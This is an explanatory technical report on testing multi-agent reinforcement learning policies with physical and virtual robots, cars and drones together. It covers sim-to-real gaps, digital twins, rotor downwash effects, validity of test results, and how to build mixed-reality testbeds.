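# Testing multi-agent reinforcement learning policies with physical and virtual agents together before deployment

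## Multi-agent policies, the sim-to-real gap and mixed-reality tests

A mixed-reality test puts physical robots, vehicles or aircraft in the same live scenario as simulated ones, and both kinds respond to each other. For example, a physical car may brake for a simulated car, which may swerve because the physical one braked late. Engineers run such tests when they have only one or two of the machines, or when they have the whole group but do not want to risk crashing it. The policies tested here come from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains several agents by trial and reward in an environment where each agent's outcome depends on the others. Most of that training takes place in simulation, so anyone planning to deploy the policies needs to find out how they behave on hardware.

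### How agents learn to act together

In robotics, an agent is a decision-maker that usually controls one machine. At each time step it receives an observation, such as its own speed and a neighbour's position, and its policy, a trained function, turns observations into an action. A reward is a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over a whole run, called an episode. Cooperating agents may share a single reward, while in a race a reward for one agent means a loss for another.

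Agents rarely observe everything that matters, a condition called partial observability. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines a policy as a mapping from an agent's whole local history of observations and actions to its next action. Many policies use only the latest observation. Amato warns that these can perform arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they work well when the history adds little information.

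In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm can use information from all the agents, but after training each agent acts only on the information available to it. Under independent training, each agent learns separately, using only its own experience and treating the other agents as part of the environment.

Either way, the result is hard to evaluate. In Amato's formal model, the next state follows the probability Pr(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state and a is the joint action, the list of what every agent just did. Each agent's environment therefore depends on what the others do. If the others keep fixed policies, agent 1 faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state includes the histories of all the others. Replacing its co-players (the other agents it interacts with, friendly or not) changes that problem, even if agent 1's own policy and machine stay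 the same. A success rate therefore describes how a policy performs with the particular co-players in the test.

Small physical errors also spread from one agent to another. Suppose that car A's brakes engage a tenth of a second later than in the simulator. Car A stops slightly further into a junction, so car B steers wider to get round it and enters car C's lane. B and C may then collide, even though the simulator modelled their hardware perfectly. Testing car A alone on an empty track would reveal the late braking but not the resulting collision.

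### Four cars at an intersection

Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024), in *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins*, trained a policy at Clemson University for four small cars crossing a four-way intersection with no traffic control and two lanes in each direction. Each car has to reach a goal on the far side without hitting another car or leaving its lane.

A car's observation consists of 14 numbers. Two give the position of its goal relative to itself. Each of the three other cars adds four more: two for relative position, one for the difference in heading and one for speed. The cars share this information through vehicle-to-vehicle messages. They have no map, and in this task they use no camera or laser scanner, so the lane edges affect the policy only through the reward. Each action sets the throttle and steering, so a car can avoid a collision by slowing down or swerving.

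The reward has three parts:

- A safe crossing earns 1 point.
- A collision or a lane violation costs 0.425 times the remaining distance to the goal, so an early crash costs more than a late one.
- At every other step the car earns a small amount, 0.01 divided by its distance to the goal (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Without this trickle, the training algorithm would have very little to go on until some car happened to get across.

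All four cars' experience updates one common policy, which each car then applies to its own observations. This is centralised training with decentralised execution.

For the trials outside pure simulation, Samak and colleagues used one physical car and three virtual ones. The physical car drove in an open space with no intersection. Its synchronised twin, a virtual copy of the car, drove in a virtual intersection with the three virtual cars. The policy chose an action for the twin, the physical car carried it out, and software updated the twin's position from the car's own estimate of where it had ended up. Each of the four agents took a turn as the physical car over the series of trials. Samak and colleagues cite money, space, energy and safety as reasons a full physical fleet may not be feasible.

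### The gap between simulation and reality

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in reality. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, list the usual causes: noisy sensors, delays between a command and its effect, inaccurate models and surroundings that vary. Roboticists still use simulation despite the gap, and the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as the cost-effective way to develop robots.

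Studies define "reality" differently when they measure the sim-to-real gap. In the four-car trials, it was a mixed-reality test in which three of the four cars were virtual in every run. Beerwerth and colleagues used a test in which every agent was a real vehicle. The two figures therefore measure different gaps and cannot be ranked together.

Zero-shot transfer means putting a simulation-trained policy on hardware without further training. It is the most demanding way to cross the gap, but also the easiest to interpret, because the policy being tested is exactly the one trained in the simulator. Engineers often prepare for it with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics, noise and delays during training so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. For the intersection, Samak and colleagues added random noise to the cars' positions, headings, speeds and commands. They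 also ran many copies of the intersection in parallel with different surface friction and message delays, up to 10 milliseconds in the milder setting and 20 in the stronger one. More variation can make a policy worse, because one that has to cope with every surface may drive poorly on the one it gets. In system identification, engineers instead measure the hardware and fit the simulator to it.

### Kinds of test, from simulation to the field

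Plain simulation is the cheapest way to test a policy, and crashes damage no hardware. The simulator that Beerwerth and colleagues used moves each car by a simple geometric model and applies every command instantly and without noise. Simulators can also run many copies of a scene at once. Samak and colleagues trained on a single laptop with up to 25 copies of the intersection, 100 cars in all. But a simulator contains only the physics that someone wrote into it, and the policy is often tested in the same simulator it trained in.

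A digital-twin simulation is a detailed simulation fitted to a particular physical system and run without it. The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab, a testbed with 20 miniature cars, has one. The simulation uses a vehicle model based on logs of the real cars, includes imperfect sensors and actuators, and runs the same trajectory-following software as the cars. Using the same software matters because some policies lose performance when first run with the real control software, before any real physics is involved. To build such a simulation, somebody must already own the hardware and have recorded its behavior. The model will probably lack any fault that never appeared in the logs.

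In a mixed-reality test, at least one agent is a physical car with real motors, tyres and a battery. The virtual agents respond to what the car actually does, which may differ from what the policy commanded. Testers can easily add more virtual agents, and a collision with one does no damage. However, they have to build a live link between the physical and virtual worlds, which introduces its own delays and tracking errors. The virtual agents also still follow modelled physics. A test with only one physical car therefore can't show how the errors of two real cars interact, and the braking example above depended on that interaction.

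All-physical tests at small scale are awkward to run. When Beerwerth and colleagues tried five miniature cars, frequent collisions forced repeated manual resets, so they settled on three. The cars are 1:18 scale and usually drive below 2 metres per second. Inertia, friction and delays do not shrink in proportion to length, so a miniature car is a poor guide to how a full-size one handles. The same group concluded from earlier work that small testbeds are good for evaluating motion planning and communication software but weak at representing interactions with the surrounding environment. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that such testbeds typically lack varied weather, lighting and traffic, and that the number of robots limits the scenarios they can stage.

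Only a full-scale field trial combines the right mass, speed, sensors and weather. But field trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and the events of most interest are so rare that a test fleet on public roads would wait a long time for them. Mcity's *Combining real and virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018) cites US figures of one police-reportable accident every 530,000 miles and one fatal crash roughly every 100 million miles.

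This order is a rule of thumb, because a test can be realistic in some ways and not in others. A full-size car in virtual traffic has real vehicle dynamics, but the other vehicles are simulated. Four miniature cars on a laboratory floor are all physical, but their dynamics differ from those of full-size cars. Which test is closer to deployment depends on what is likely to go wrong.

### Two meanings of "digital twin"

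Researchers use "digital twin" for two different things. Samak and colleagues mean a live virtual copy that stays synchronised with a physical car. Ahmad and colleagues use the term in the same way. Their twin is a vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA with its simulated physics switched off, and software continually moves it to match the real robot's position. Beerwerth and colleagues mean a fitted simulation model that runs without the physical cars. A policy "evaluated on a digital twin" may therefore have driven a real vehicle or run only in simulation.

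*Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a "mixed digital twin". Besides the usual physical and virtual spaces, it has a third space where entities from both interact in real time. One participant is a car that a person drives from a driving simulator, so in this report's terms the setup is a mixed-reality test with a human co-player.

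### Early mixed-reality experiments

Mixed reality came to robotics from computer graphics, where the term covered almost any blend of physical and virtual scenes. In *Mixed Reality for Robotics*, Hönig, Milanes and colleagues (2015) narrowed the definition to require physical and virtual objects together, real-time interaction, and a spatial mapping between the two worlds. They also wanted each world to affect the other, which rules out a graphic simply overlaid on a video feed.

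In one demonstration by Hönig and colleagues, two real 27-gram quadcopters followed two virtual humans, so an error could not hurt anyone. In another, six real quadcopters and four simulated ones covered an area together. The real ones strayed noticeably further from their planned paths. The researchers attributed this to air currents, unreliable radio links that delayed control, and other uncertainties of real hardware, none of which the simulation included. They saw the mixed swarm as a way to tune a simulator, since real and simulated quadcopters flew side by side, and as a step towards putting all the parts into one physical space.

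Three years later Phan, Hönig and Ayanian, in *Mixed Reality Collaboration between Human-Agent Teams*, connected two laboratories through a shared virtual environment. Two people and four drones at one site, and one person and two drones at the other, had to pass through the same narrow doorway, which physically existed at only one site. The drones followed programmed rules rather than learned policies.

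In November 2018, Mcity, a partnership led by the University of Michigan, described testing full-size cars on its closed track with what it called augmented reality. The cars received wireless messages about computer-generated traffic and reacted to it. A car might stop several yards short of a traffic light, for example, because a virtual vehicle was ahead of it. Mcity claimed that the method could speed up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times, depending on the scenario. That estimate concerns how quickly a tester can get through scenarios, and does not establish that a car which passes them is safe on a road.

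The following year, Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) added learning in *Multi-Vehicle Mixed Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving*. They put one real DeepRacer, a 1:18-scale car, on a three-lane laboratory circuit with twelve moving virtual vehicles and four stationary ones. The car needed to experience collisions to learn, and collisions with virtual vehicles caused no damage. Straight from simulation, it hit nearly every obstacle, perhaps because the real vehicle responded more slowly than the simulated one. After further training in mixed reality, it had almost stopped colliding, but it had also become so cautious that virtual traffic piled up behind it, which shows how one agent's adjustment can create problems for others. The other vehicles followed hand-written rules, so the experiment did not test how several learned policies interact.

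Recent testbeds use the same basic arrangement. *VirTooS* (2026), a toolkit for managing fleets of mobile robots, includes a run with one physical robot and three virtual ones, the same split as at the Clemson intersection. Ahmad and colleagues mix physical robots with simulated vehicles on a shared road network. The controller they tested relies on explicit safety constraints and is not a MARL policy, so their experiments are better evidence of how to build a mixed-reality testbed than of how learned multi-agent behaviour transfers to hardware.

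## Deciding what the test should show and which agents must be physical

Before choosing any hardware, a team planning a mixed-reality test should write down the claim it hopes to make from the results. To find out whether a car can follow its policy's steering commands, the team needs one real car and some virtual traffic. Measuring how often a fleet will crash requires most of the fleet to be physical, because even a thousand good runs with a single real car would leave the fleet's crash rate unknown.

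### Four claims and the tests they need

The simplest claim to test is that the hardware can execute the policy's commands. This depends on one machine's motors, tyres and battery, and on the delay between a command and the resulting motion. One physical agent is therefore enough, as long as the virtual agents force it into the manoeuvres it will need in deployment, such as hard braking and late swerves. In their intersection trials, Samak and colleagues put a turf mat under the physical car. Their best policy's success rate fell from 80% on the normal surface to below 50% on the mat, and further training on the mat raised it to about 75%. The other three cars were virtual throughout, but the test could still detect the problem because it arose between the physical car's tyres and the mat.

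A team may instead claim that the policy copes with its co-players' reactions. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to race small drones at up to 22 metres per second, and flew as many as four real drones together. For comparison, they trained other policies alone on the track, with no information about opponents. In simulation, these solo policies had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds, but when four copies raced each other, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate because every copy picked the same racing line. Simulated opponents were enough to reveal this problem, which a test on an empty track would have missed. The number of physical agents therefore matters less for this claim than whether the virtual ones react as the deployed co-players will.

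Running policies A and B through the same imperfect test can show that A is safer only if the test's imperfections affect both equally. Suppose drone policy A passes 15 cm beneath its teammates while B keeps a metre away. Virtual teammates don't disturb the air, so A may look better because it takes the shorter route. With real teammates, the disturbed air may make A's drone crash.

"Safer" also needs a definition before the trials start. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the solo policies of Geles and colleagues won most often but also crashed most often. Policies trained against a varied pool of opponents were 0.03 seconds a lap slower but finished far more races.

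The hardest claim to support is that the deployed team will fail less often than a stated rate, say once in 10,000 trips. Because this is an absolute rate for the whole system, the machines, the co-players, the surroundings and all the ways the agents affect each other have to match deployment. The team also has to run enough trials to estimate the rate. Even all-physical tests often don't meet these requirements. Geles and colleagues list twelve trials for races between four autonomous drones, but they count each race once per drone, so there were only three races.

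### The channels between agents

Agents affect each other through several channels, and a mixed-reality test keeps some of them and loses others.

| Channel | Both agents physical | One physical, one virtual | Both virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-body dynamics: how each machine responds to its commands | Real for both | Real for the physical agent only | Modelled |
| Sensing: how one agent detects the other | Real if they use their own sensors on each other | Simulated, since software has to supply data about the virtual agent | Simulated |
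| Communication: messages between agents | Real if messages travel over the radio link planned for deployment | Real at the physical agent's end at most | Simulated |
| Physical influence: contact, airflow, blocked views, radio interference | Real | Absent for the physical agent, modelled at best for the virtual one | Modelled, or absent if the simulator omits it |
| Strategic reaction: acting differently because of what the other does | Real if both run their deployment policies | Real decisions if the virtual agent runs its deployment policy | Real decisions, on the same condition, about modelled motion |

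Own-body dynamics belongs in the table even though it concerns one machine, because the other agents have to respond to how that machine moves. If a car brakes late, for example, the car behind it has to adjust.

The channels between two physical agents can be real or simulated, depending on how the team wires up the testbed. In the testbed of Ahmad and colleagues, the robots receive camera and laser-scanner data from simulated sensors on their twins. One robot therefore detects another only as a vehicle in the CARLA simulator, and a dirty lens or a shiny bumper would not affect what it detects.

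Communication in the same testbed is partly real. The robots exchange messages over Wi-Fi with a roadside unit, a computer that coordinates the traffic. The virtual vehicles' software runs on that computer, so their messages to it don't use Wi-Fi. With five robots and seven virtual vehicles, the network carries messages from only five vehicles, whereas twelve would compete for it in an all-physical fleet.

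Samak and colleagues also raced two cars, one physical and one virtual. Each policy received its car's speed and 27 laser-scanner distances across 270 degrees. The opponent existed only on the virtual track, so the physical car's scan came from its twin there. The race therefore tested real steering and tyre grip, but not how well a real laser scanner detects a moving opponent.

Testers can easily forget that a virtual lorry does not hide a real pedestrian from a real camera unless somebody writes software to edit the image. Without that software, the physical car has a better view than it would have in traffic.

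### Counting the pairs

A simple count shows how much of the interaction in a test is between real machines. One agent may affect another more strongly than it is affected in return, so the count treats A's effect on B and B's effect on A as separate, ordered pairs. N agents form N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If k of the agents are physical, these divide into:

- k(k − 1) pairs in which both agents are physical
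- 2k(N − k) pairs with one physical and one virtual agent
- (N − k)(N − k − 1) pairs in which both are virtual.

| Test | N | k | Both physical | Mixed | Both virtual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car race, Samak and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Intersection, Samak and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning run, Ahmad and colleagues | 12 | 5 | 20 | 70 | 42 | 132 |
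| Four-drone race, Geles and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The share of pairs in which both agents are physical is much smaller than the share of agents that are physical. In the twelve-vehicle run, 42% of the vehicles were physical, but only 15% of the pairs were. Ahmad and colleagues report that more than half of the agents were physical in their later evaluation runs. But if seven of twelve robots were physical, just under a third of the pairs would be, and it would take nine physical robots to make more than half of the pairs physical.

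A team should look hardest at pairs of agents that come close together, since two cars at opposite ends of a map may never influence each other. If both agents in such a pair will be physical in deployment but at least one is virtual in the test, the test either omits their physical influence on each other or models it.

Repeating trials with one physical car and three virtual ones gives a more precise estimate of how the policy performs in that set-up, but no observation of two physical cars meeting. Samak and colleagues ran 16 trials with a physical car at the intersection. If the true success rate in that set-up were 50%, chance alone would typically move the result by about 12 percentage points. With 1,600 independent trials, that would shrink to about one point. Letting each of the four agents take a turn as the physical one would not fill the gap either, because two of them are never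 physical at once.

### What a virtual drone leaves out: rotor downwash

A drone stays up by pushing air down, and this downwash hits anything flying below. In *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025) measured the effect using two palm-sized Crazyflie drones. They fixed both drones to force sensors, ran the motors at hover power and moved one to different positions above the other.

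With the upper drone 13 cm directly above it, the lower drone's thrust fell to 65% of its normal hover value. The upper drone kept 90%, so the pair count has to treat A above B and B above A as separate cases. The lower drone recovered its thrust once the upper one was about 10 cm to the side or 62 cm above. At a sideways offset of 6.5 cm, the upper drone's downwash hit only part of the lower one and tended to tip it over. At the same separation, the lower drone had less thrust while the upper one was approaching than while it was moving away, so a table of forces at fixed distances does not fully describe a fast pass.

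Now suppose the upper drone is virtual. Software gives the physical drone underneath its neighbour's position, but the air around it is still. The physical drone keeps its full thrust, so the policy passes the test without facing the loss of a third of its lift that a real upper drone would cause. If the physical drone is on top instead, the simulator can apply a downwash model to the virtual drone below, and the result is only as good as that model. When the physical drone is underneath, a tester could also make it cut its own thrust by the amount the model predicts. This would test the policy's ability to recover, but only from the predicted disturbance.

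The drones on the force sensors could not move or correct themselves. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested drones in free flight, flying two Crazyflies one above the other, 30 or 40 cm apart, for 60 runs. They compared controllers that ignored downwash with others that corrected for it. In one type of controller, a physics formula for the airflow cut the largest height error by 30%. Adding a small neural network trained on 28 seconds of flight cut the remaining error by another 43%, to about 10 cm. These percentages imply that the largest error was about 25 cm without any correction. The abstract gives a smaller average improvement in tracking, 31%, and each condition had only five flights, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

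Earlier work supports this. In *Neural-Swarm*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) found that worst-case height errors were up to four times smaller once their controller had learned the interactions between drones. *Neural-Swarm2* (2020) extended the approach to drones of two sizes, in tasks with two to sixteen drones, and at least halved the worst-case height error. Both used conventional flight controllers with learned corrections rather than MARL policies, but the same aerodynamic interactions affect drones flown by MARL policies.

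Making two drones physical solves the problem for that pair, but not necessarily for a larger team. In *Modeling Aggregate Downwash Forces for Dense Multirotor Flight*, Gielis, Shankar and colleagues (2023) fixed one drone to a force-measuring stand and flew up to three others over it to test whether adding up the forces each drone produces alone would predict the total force. With three drones in a line 30 cm above the stand, this worked fairly well, with a largest error under 20% of the measured force. At 1.3 m it failed because the streams of air had merged, concentrating the force towards the middle of the formation instead of producing a distinct peak under each drone. A model that could represent such group effects reduced the error in vertical force by 42 to 57%, depending on the formation.

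If three drones will stack up in deployment, the test needs at least three physical drones. All-physical groups of three are even rarer than all-physical pairs. If five of twelve agents are physical, only 10 of the 220 possible groups of three (less than 5%) are all physical.

Sometimes the whole task depends on a physical interaction that is missing when an object is virtual. In *Drone Soccer* (2026), a learned policy uses only downwash to push a ball towards a goal. A virtual ball would move according to the simulator's airflow formula. If training had used the same formula, the test would check the policy against the assumption it had learned from.

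An imperfect airflow model can still be good enough for training. Geles and colleagues trained their racing policies with simulated downwash that they call "only a very coarse approximation", and the policies raced physical drones without further training. No drone crashed in the races between two or three of them, but finding this out required flying several physical drones together.

### Construct, internal and external validity

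Researchers separate three ways in which a sound-looking result can mislead.

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is claimed to measure. Ahmad and colleagues tested their controller in different weather conditions simulated in CARLA and found near-perfect success rates. The weather changed the simulated cameras' images, but the robots drove on a laboratory floor. The result therefore supports a claim about seeing in bad weather, but not about stopping on a wet road.

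An all-physical test can have the same weakness. Geles and colleagues report an average race completion of 90.87% for races between four autonomous drones. This is the average fraction of the course flown before a crash. With twelve entries of 21 gates each, it corresponds to 229 of 252 gates, or 23 missed. One entry can miss at most 21 gates, so at least two of the twelve (17%) did not finish, rather than the 9% that the average might suggest. A test used to support a claim about failure rates should therefore count the entries that failed.

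Internal validity is the extent to which the change under study caused the difference in the results. In five one-against-one races, the drone policy averaged 100% completion and a champion human pilot averaged 53%. The policy received the exact position and speed of every drone from a 42-camera tracking system, while the pilot flew by onboard video. The two therefore differed in sensing as well as decision-making, and the races cannot show which difference led to the policy's higher completion rate. Mixed-reality tests have a similar problem. If a policy does worse with a physical car than in simulation, the cause may be the car or the delay in the link between the physical and virtual worlds.

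External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other machines, places and numbers of agents. The racing policy had a perfect record with three drones but not with four. In simulation, its completion rate fell from about 90% with four drones to 56% with eight. The downwash distances also do not transfer directly to other drones. The effect faded at 62 cm for a drone that weighs about 27 grams, but Gielis and colleagues, using other drones, still measured strong forces 1.4 m above the stand, at the top of their test space. Kiran and colleagues express their distances in multiples of the drone's arm length to make such comparisons easier, but the distances still need to be checked on the larger drone.

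### When virtual agents are good enough

Mixed reality has practical advantages that can outweigh these losses. A team can spend less on machines and repairs, test with more agents than it owns, and stage near misses that it would never risk with a full physical fleet. *VirTooS* needed only one physical robot to try out its navigation software among moving neighbours. Tests are also more repeatable, since virtual co-players can start every run from exactly the same positions. Their later movements still vary because they respond to a physical agent that moves slightly differently each time.

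These advantages come with few drawbacks when the test is meant to show whether one machine can carry out commands. That machine executes its commands physically, and the virtual agents only have to create the right situations.

Mixed reality also works for claims about co-players' reactions when the agents affect each other mainly through their positions and speeds. For example, cars keep their distance at a junction by slowing down when another car is in the way, and a virtual car can have the same effect as a real one if the policy receives its position by message. Drones in tight formation and robots carrying a load together do not meet this condition, because they push on each other through the air or the load.

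Comparisons between policies are reasonable under the same condition. Ahmad and colleagues compared their learned controller with two hand-tuned versions and a standard traffic model, all in mixed reality. With twelve vehicles, the learned controller brought every vehicle to its destination without a collision, while the others did so for 50 to 59% of vehicles. The margin is wide, and nothing suggests that the missing channels favoured one controller. However, the score combines robots and virtual vehicles, so the baselines' failures could have come from either.

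Mixed-reality tests alone can't establish a failure rate for the deployed team, because any channel missing from the test could cause additional failures that go uncounted. Poor results from these tests are therefore more useful than good ones. If a policy already fails too often among virtual agents, and the developers have ruled out faults in the testbed, there is little reason to build the full fleet yet.

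When a team has only a few physical agents, it should put them in the positions where physical influence is strongest. In a twelve-drone display, these are the positions of the drones that pass over and under one another. Drones on the far side of the formation can stay virtual, at least until the team starts adding physical agents in stages. To find the critical positions, the team can first run the policy in simulation and record how close each pair comes. For Crazyflies, a pair is critical if it passes within about 15 cm horizontally and 62 cm vertically. If three drones come that close together, all three should be physical.

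## Connecting physical and virtual agents in one running test

After a team chooses which agents will be physical, it has to run them in the same scenario as the virtual ones. A loop of measurements and commands that repeats many times a second connects the two groups, and any fault in the loop can change the policy's score.

### One control cycle

Take one physical car driving across an empty floor while its synchronised twin approaches a virtual junction with virtual traffic.

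The cycle begins with an estimate of the car's position, heading and speed, which can come from cameras around the room or from the car's own sensors. Both sources can be wrong. Wheel encoders count wheel turns, so they overestimate distance when the wheels spin without gripping, and a camera system can lose a car for a moment and then report it somewhere else. The car's position also has to be measured from the same point in the physical and virtual worlds. In the DeepRacer experiments, Mitchell and colleagues used the centre of the rear axle in both the tracking system and the simulator. If one of them had used the middle of the body, the virtual twin would have been several centimetres out of place.

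Software then moves the twin to match the estimate. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (Quan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a full-size vehicle connected to the CARLA driving simulator. The test site and the simulator may have different origins and axis directions, so the software rotates and shifts every position. It also reverses the sign of the heading if one world counts angles clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Without that reversal, a left turn on the track becomes a right turn in the simulator. The ordinary average of 179° and −179° is 0°, so smoothing a noisy heading with ordinary averages could briefly point the twin backwards. Quan and colleagues avoid this by smoothing along the shortest arc between the two angles.

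Their vehicle normally reports its state 10 times a second, while CARLA may run at 60 frames a second. Between reports, the software extrapolates on the assumption that speed v and turn rate ω stay constant. If the last report put the car at (x, y) with heading θ, the twin's position Δt seconds later is:

- x + (v/ω) × [sin(θ + ωΔt) − sin θ]
- y − (v/ω) × [cos(θ + ωΔt) − cos θ]

This moves the twin along a circular arc. On a straight road ω is zero, so the software needs a separate straight-line formula to avoid dividing by zero. Δt is the age of the last report plus a small calibrated allowance for any remaining delay. The extrapolation assumes constant speed, but the error from braking is small over such short times. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² is 9 cm short of the extrapolated point after 150 ms. Without extrapolation, the twin of a car travelling at 30 m/s would be about 4.5 m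 behind the car after the same 150 ms.

The simulator then calculates what the twin would sense, which may be a list of neighbours' positions, a set of laser distances or a camera image. All the positions in that calculation should come from the same instant. If the twin's position is current but a neighbour's is 100 ms old, the calculated distance between them is wrong even though both measurements were accurate.

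The policy turns each observation into an action. It should run at the same rate as in training. If a policy trained to act every 20 ms is called every 100 ms, each steering command is held five times as long.

The command then has to reach the hardware in a form it interprets correctly. Quan and colleagues pack acceleration, braking and steering into short messages for the vehicle's internal network. One setting determines whether the vehicle treats the throttle value as an acceleration or as a percentage of pedal travel. With the wrong setting, the car would still drive but respond wrongly to every throttle command. Messages can also get lost, so a car that keeps executing its last command until a new one arrives needs a time limit after which it stops by itself.

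Finally the hardware moves, and the next measurement starts a new cycle. If that measurement comes before the car has responded to the last command, it still shows the car off course, and the policy steers further. The car overshoots, the policy corrects too late in the other direction, and the car weaves down the lane, which an observer could easily blame on the steering.

### The Clemson and Boston testbeds

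Testbeds differ mainly in where the state estimate comes from and which computer runs the policy. In the Clemson system, the physical car estimates its own state, using an indoor positioning system for location, an inertial sensor for heading and wheel encoders for speed. The policy runs on the simulator's side and sends actions to the car over the link. Samak and colleagues chose on-board estimation to avoid motion capture, in which fixed cameras track reflective markers. They criticise earlier experiments for relying on motion capture because it made the set-up complicated and expensive and the policies dependent on it.

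On-board estimation keeps a realistic source of error in the test, but the score may not reflect that error. The lanes exist only in the simulator, so software has to judge lane violations from the position of the car's virtual twin, which is set by the car's own estimate. If the estimate drifts by 5 cm, the twin can stay in its lane while the physical car drives 5 cm outside the matching strip of floor. A separate tracking system that the policy never uses would expose the drift.

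Ahmad and colleagues at Boston University track several robots at once with motion-capture cameras. Software moves each robot's virtual twin in the CARLA simulator to the measured position. The twin's physics is turned off because CARLA's tyre and engine models would otherwise move it away from that position. The software may also have to set the twin's speed, since a simulator that calculates speed from its physics could treat a repositioned car as stationary.

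The roadside unit sends the robot the twin's sensor data and information about nearby vehicles, and the robot computes its commands on board. Software on the simulator's computer does the same calculation for the virtual vehicles.

| | Clemson | Boston University | DeepRacer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical agents in one run | One | Several | One |
| Source of position | The car's own estimate | Motion-capture cameras | Motion-capture cameras |
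| Where the policy or controller runs | Simulator's side | On each robot | Simulator's side, with speed control on the car |
| What the link sends to the vehicle | Throttle and steering commands | Simulated sensor data and messages | Target speed and steering angle |

If the deployed policy will run on the vehicle, the Boston arrangement is closer to deployment, because it also tests whether the on-board computer can keep up. In the Clemson arrangement, every command crosses a link that the deployed car won't have. The Boston link carries more data, though, since a camera image is far larger than two command values. Motion capture measures all the robots at the same moment, whereas vehicles that estimate their own states need closely matched clocks before anyone can compare their positions.

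Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, use a cloud server to connect the physical and virtual vehicles in their miniature testbed at Tsinghua University. The server aligns the states of all the vehicles, sends them to the driving algorithms and human drivers, and passes the resulting commands back to the vehicles. The algorithms and drivers therefore use the same traffic data, but every message has to go through the server. Quan and colleagues cite the latency of central processing as a possible weakness of an earlier version of this testbed.

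In all these systems, the physical vehicle moves first and its twin follows. *Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reversed this order for a single robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations controls a simulated arm, and the real arm copies its joint positions. Camera images correct the simulated block 60 times a second. This works for an arm whose joints can follow a reference closely. A car on a slippery floor may be unable to copy its simulated version, and the virtual traffic would then react to a car that brakes better than the real one. Quan and colleagues rejected the reversed order for their vehicle because simulated cars can accelerate or steer unrealistically fast. The physical agent should therefore move first in a test of hardware among co-players.

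### Collisions with virtual cars

A physical car cannot hit a virtual one, so the simulator has to calculate when they would have touched. Mitchell and colleagues gave every vehicle, including the physical DeepRacer, a rectangular bounding box of about 30 by 20 cm. The simulator placed the DeepRacer's box at the car's measured position. It recorded a collision when that box overlapped another vehicle's box, but the DeepRacer experienced no impact and kept driving.

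Letting the run continue after a collision suited a car that was still learning from its collisions. Collisions were counted per minute and per scenario. A test of failure rates should end at the first contact, because everything after it is unrealistic. Two real cars would have stopped, spun or blocked the lane, and a third might have run into them.

Small position errors can make the simulator record a false collision or miss a real one. The DeepRacer lanes were 30 cm wide, so two cars side by side in the centres of neighbouring lanes were 10 cm apart. If one twin were 10 cm too far to the side, the simulator could record a collision between two cars that were both driving correctly. The smallest gap in every run is therefore worth logging, as well as whether the boxes touched. If the position error is 3 cm, the collision count is uncertain by the number of runs with a smallest gap between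 0 and 3 cm.

How often the simulator checks for overlap also matters. At 50 checks a second, two model cars closing at 1.5 m/s move 3 cm relative to each other between checks, while two full-size cars closing at 60 m/s move 1.2 m, so the simulator can miss a collision where one car clips the other's corner.

A collision also cannot push a twin whose position comes from measurements. If a virtual lorry drives into the back of the twin, the twin stays at its robot's measured position, and the simulator may treat the crash as if the lorry had hit a wall. A tester can use the run to find out when contact happened, but not to assess the damage or how the vehicles would move afterwards.

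### Simulated sensing and sensor injection

A physical agent can detect virtual ones in two ways. With simulated sensing, the twin's virtual sensors produce all the data about the surroundings, and the physical agent does not use its own cameras and scanners. With sensor injection, software adds virtual objects to the data from the physical agent's real sensors.

In *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built three levels of injection for a full-size car. The simplest adds a virtual vehicle to the object list, the table of detected objects that the car's driving software uses to make decisions. Each entry gives an object's type, distance and relative speed. This method skips the detection software, though testers can add noise typical of a real radar.

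At camera level, the software renders the virtual object, places it in the live video and feeds the combined picture to the car's computer. The car then has to detect the object for itself. For the object to appear in the right place, the virtual camera needs the same position, angle and lens characteristics as the real one. If the angle is off by one degree sideways, an object 50 m away shifts by almost 90 cm. The process takes about 100 ms from camera input to injected video.

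For laser-scanner data, the software must also calculate which points a virtual vehicle would reflect and add them to the real scan. It deletes the real points behind the virtual vehicle, since otherwise the car would detect objects through it. Liu and colleagues assume that the road is empty where the virtual vehicle appears, which is easy to arrange at a proving ground and harder in traffic.

The platform was used to test automatic emergency braking. A car travelling at about 75 km/h approached a stationary virtual vehicle and stopped without contact. The results were described as highly similar to those of real road tests, but the test involved only one car braking in a straight line. A multi-agent test is harder because every physical car has to detect the same virtual car in the same place at the same moment. A 100 ms difference in when two cars receive their injected images would give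 them conflicting information about which car reached the junction first.

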